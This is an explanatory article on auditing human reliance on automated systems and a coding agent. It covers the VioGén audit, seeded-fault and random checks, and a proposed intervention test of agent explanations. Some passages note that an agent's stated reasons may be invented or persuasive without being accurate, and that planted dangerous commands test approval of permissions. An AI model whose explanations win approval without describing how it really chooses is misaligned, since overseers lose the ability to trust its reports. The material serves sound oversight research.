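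Irlenbusch describes experiments that involved several of these causes. Managers delegated too few hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overestimated their own ability, and they delegated more after feedback on their own errors. Experienced workers were more reluctant to follow an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the consequences of its mistakes. People can also delegate for reasons unrelated to performance. In two experiments involving real donations, participants delegated moral choices to an AI more often than to another person, apparently to shift responsibility.

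Pressure from managers can keep staff from overriding an algorithm even when they disagree with it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. A reviewer who read the advisers' log only as a record of trust would have mistaken the effects of this pressure for trust.

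### The tasks nobody delegated

A log contains the agent's results only for the tasks Tara delegated. If she kept the difficult ones, the agent's success rate is higher than it would have been on all the tasks.

A reviewer can deal with this by calculating the best and worst cases. In weeks 1 to 4, the agent succeeded on 57 edits and Tara kept 40. If it had done all 100 edits, its success rate would have been between 57% (if it had failed on every edit she kept) and 97% (if it had succeeded on all of them). The break-even figure of 85.7% falls inside that range, so the reviewer can't tell from the log whether she should have delegated more.

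| Group | Worst case | Best case | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits, weeks 1–4 | 57% | 97% | 85.7% |
| Migrations, weeks 1–4 | 15% | 95% | 90% |
| Edits, weeks 5–8 | 86% | 96% | 85.7% |
| Migrations, weeks 5–8 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The finding about the later migrations holds under this test, because even if the agent would have successfully completed all four that Tara kept, it would have succeeded on only 70% of the 20. These limits describe only the listed tasks and do not include the uncertainty about future ones.

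In the later period, Tara delegated 30 more edits than before, and the agent had 29 more successes. If the work and the agent stayed the same, the edits she had kept for herself earlier were probably not much harder than the others. Delegating each one would then have saved her an average of 6.5 minutes (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60), so keeping all 40 took her about 260 minutes longer than delegating them would have. This is some evidence of disuse, but the log cannot confirm that the work and the agent stayed the same.

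### VioGén: a review without the key data

The same gaps affect a well-known audit of how people use an automated risk score. Spain's VioGén system, which the Ministry of the Interior launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who reports violence by her partner or former partner will be attacked again. At the time of the audit, police officers filled in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the system assigned one of five risk levels, which determined how much protection the woman received. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

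The figure that officers follow VioGén's recommendation in 95% of cases comes from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, although EDPS reports it as a finding of an external audit. The audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), cites that work for the figure, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. The figure therefore predates the version of the form that police adopted in 2019. Eticas also gives it once as a share of officers instead of cases, which would mean something different.

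EDPS notes that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also questions how independently officers judge. Eticas concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. The 95% figure alone cannot support that conclusion, because it does not show whether officers raised the right scores. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts likewise did not show whether users refused the right commands.

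The rule against lowering a score also hides disagreement. Suppose an officer thinks the score is too low in 5% of cases, too high in 15% and right in the rest. The officer agrees with VioGén 80% of the time, but the log would show 95% agreement. A reviewer therefore needs to know which decisions the system allowed before interpreting the ones people made. A heavier workload can also raise the agreement rate, even if officers' trust stays the same. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic score when the Covid-19 pandemic gave them more work.

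Checking whether officers were right to accept the scores requires data on what happened afterwards, and the Ministry did not give Eticas its data. The auditors instead used public court records of homicides from 2009 to 2019. In the regions that used VioGén, they found 126 women who had been killed by a partner or former partner after reporting him to the police. Of these women, 71 had received no police protection and 55 had received some.

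These records show failures of protection, but a reviewer cannot tell from them who made the mistake. They reflect the whole process, including judges' decisions, and do not separate VioGén's original score from the officer's final one. They also leave out everyone who survived, so a reviewer cannot use them to tell how often a low score was right.

Even the Ministry's full data would leave some outcomes unknown. If an officer raises a score and no attack follows, the original score may have been right, or the extra protection may have prevented an attack. A randomised comparison would distinguish these cases, but Eticas cites researchers who rule out a control group on legal, ethical and social grounds.

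The audit's comparison of groups shows why intervals matter. It reports that women without children systematically received lower risk scores, based on the fact that 6 of 21 such victims had received protection, compared with 48 of 100 victims with children. The Wilson intervals for these two rates overlap, at 14% to 50% and 38% to 58%. A difference this large could arise by chance roughly one time in ten, and the records contain protection decisions, not scores. The finding is a good reason to examine the Ministry's data, but it does not establish that the scores are biased.

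A single case cannot settle how much officers should rely on VioGén either. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, whom the system classed as low risk in Madrid in 2022. Police accepted the score, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The article also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. To judge the officers' reliance, a reviewer would need to know which signs they could have seen at the time but the score left out, and how often similar signs had preceded an attack.

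### Planting known faults

A reviewer who cannot find out which real decisions were right can use a *seeded test*, which places a known bad item among real ones to see whether the person notices. EDPS cites Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments during baggage screening and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed the item. EDPS expects this to keep screeners attentive, but reports no results. Anthropic similarly planted a dangerous command among harmless permission prompts.

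To test Tara, a colleague could write a migration that deletes a column the shop still needs and ask her to approve it. The test must run on a copy of the database so that no one is harmed if she misses the fault. The EDPS advises organisations to plant such faults regularly when they can do so without affecting individuals or operators' performance, and to record how accurately and quickly people respond.

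A detection rate estimated from a few planted faults is imprecise. If Tara catches 8 of 10, the interval for her rate runs from 49% to 94%. If she catches 40 of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%. The test also needs migrations known to be good, since someone who refused every migration would catch all the faults. If planted faults are much more common than real ones, people may learn to look harder than they normally would.

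Seeded tests measure how well someone checks the agent's work, which is not the same as trust. Tara might think the agent is excellent but check every migration because her employer requires it. She might also distrust it and still miss a fault because she doesn't know enough to recognise it.

### Random checks

Random checks can supply some of the missing outcomes. The agent can attempt a random sample of the edits Tara keeps for herself, working in a separate copy of the code. Random sampling prevents Tara and the reviewer from choosing the easy edits.

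Delegated tasks need checking as well, because some recorded successes may be unnoticed failures. Suppose a colleague examines 9 of the 86 successful edits from weeks 5 to 8 and finds one wrong. If the rest have the same error rate, about ten of the 86 are hidden failures, and the agent's true success rate is about 85%, just below break-even. One error in nine is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to check more edits.

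The EDPS suggests checking a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome. It warns that these checks come after the decision, when harm may already have happened, and recommends a higher rate where the risk is greater or the system is less certain. A reviewer might therefore check every migration but only a tenth of the edits. The reviewer would then need a separate estimate for each group, because pooling the checked tasks without adjusting for the different rates would give migrations too much weight.

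### Asking for numbers and reasons

Tara's log shows that she misused the agent for migrations, but not whether she overtrusted it. It would help to ask her how many of the next ten migrations she expects the agent to get right, and how many she would get right herself. If she answered 9 or 10 for the agent in week 7, she probably overtrusted it. If she answered 6 and delegated anyway, the cause was more likely a deadline, an instruction or a misjudgment of how serious a failure would be.

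The best times to ask are when she grants or revokes a permission, with a few random times in between. Asking only at changes would miss the long periods when her expectations shift without affecting her decisions.

Written reasons can also help a reviewer. A software architect quoted in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* says that when someone overrides a system, companies often record the final result but not the disagreement. A reviewer then cannot tell the override from an ordinary decision.

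A record of decisions without reasons can reveal a pattern across cases, but not why someone made a particular decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score but did not have to explain why they accepted or ignored it, as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac compared many of these sentences and found that judges gave Black defendants terms 12% to 24% longer than those they gave White defendants with the same score.

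Lumbroso acknowledges that requiring reasons might not have reduced that difference, because people can also use a reason to justify a decision they have already made. Asking Tara for her reason when she decides, before she knows the result, reduces that risk, but she may still write what she thinks her employer wants to read.

### Testing a record by intervention

Lumbroso also raises a more basic problem, which is that the text of an explanation may not reveal whether it informs its reader or merely wins their approval. Lumbroso therefore argues that a reviewer should judge a record "by intervention and comparison, never by inspection alone".

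For this to work, each important decision has to come with a condition under which it would have been different. Suppose Tara's agent changes a table directly and writes that it did so because the table is small, and that it would have worked on a copy first if the table had more than ten million rows. Lumbroso's test of such a record has two parts:

- A second reader who took no part in the work sees only the record. The reader predicts what the agent would do if the task were different, for example if the table had 50 million rows.
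- The same version of the model then receives the original task and the changed one in fresh sessions, without seeing the record. The reviewer checks whether its choice changes as predicted.

The reviewer also makes a change that should not matter, such as renaming the project. There are four possible results.

| | The agent's choice changes | The agent's choice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The record predicts a change** | The prediction holds | The stated condition may be invented or irrelevant |
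| **The record predicts no change** | An unstated reason may have affected the choice | The prediction holds |

A failed prediction is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the record is false. The model may vary from one run to the next, so the reviewer should repeat both versions of the task. The new session may also lack information that the agent had when it made the original choice. A correct prediction shows that the record describes how the agent chooses, but it doesn't show that the choice was good.

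The condition has to be specific enough to test. Lumbroso examined ten such statements from real use and found that all ten described how hard it would be to reverse the decision, but none described what would trigger a reversal. If the agent had written that copying the table would take two extra hours, the reader could not have predicted what the agent would do with a larger table.

The proposal comes from a position paper, and Lumbroso has not yet run the test. The test should give better evidence than reading the agent's explanations, because an agent can write a convincing reason more easily than it can make its later behaviour fit one. But it evaluates the agent's records, not Tara's trust. A reviewer also cannot rerun her decision in a fresh session, because she remembers the first one.

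A weaker version might work for people. In week 5, Tara could write down what would make her revoke the permission, and the reviewer could later check whether she revoked it when that happened. Suppose she wrote that she would stop after two failures in one week. There were two failures in week 6, but she still delegated four of the five migrations in week 7. She may have forgotten her rule, changed her mind for a good reason or felt unable to stop because of a deadline, so the reviewer would still have to ask her.

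### When people work to the measure

A review can change the behaviour it measures, especially if the results affect someone's job. EDPS lists the frequency of overrides as a possible performance indicator for human oversight. If Tara's employer expected her to override at least 5% of the agent's work, she could meet the target in weeks 5 to 8 by refusing five or six trivial edits, without looking at any migrations. A target for few overrides would be just as bad, because she could meet it by accepting everything.

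Speed targets have a similar effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), an automated system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and often produced debt notices. EDPS reports that staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. A log of those approvals would have looked like evidence of strong trust in the system.

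Tara could also improve the figures in her review without making better decisions. She could raise the agent's measured success rate by delegating only the easiest edits. Or she could split one edit into ten, which would add nine tasks to the list and make the migrations look like a smaller part of her work. Counting the minutes gained and lost, as in the fourth step, makes splitting edits less useful, because ten small edits save no more time than the original one.

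Seeded faults are harder to anticipate than a target for overrides, as long as people know the tests exist but not when they will come. Colleagues may still warn each other, or learn to recognise planted items by some detail that real faults lack. It helps to change the items regularly and to keep the results, like the records themselves, out of performance reviews. EDPS recommends investigating the causes of a failure instead of looking for someone to blame. In Tara's case, the investigation might find that the agent used a single prompt to ask permission for both migrations and edits, so she could not approve one without the other.
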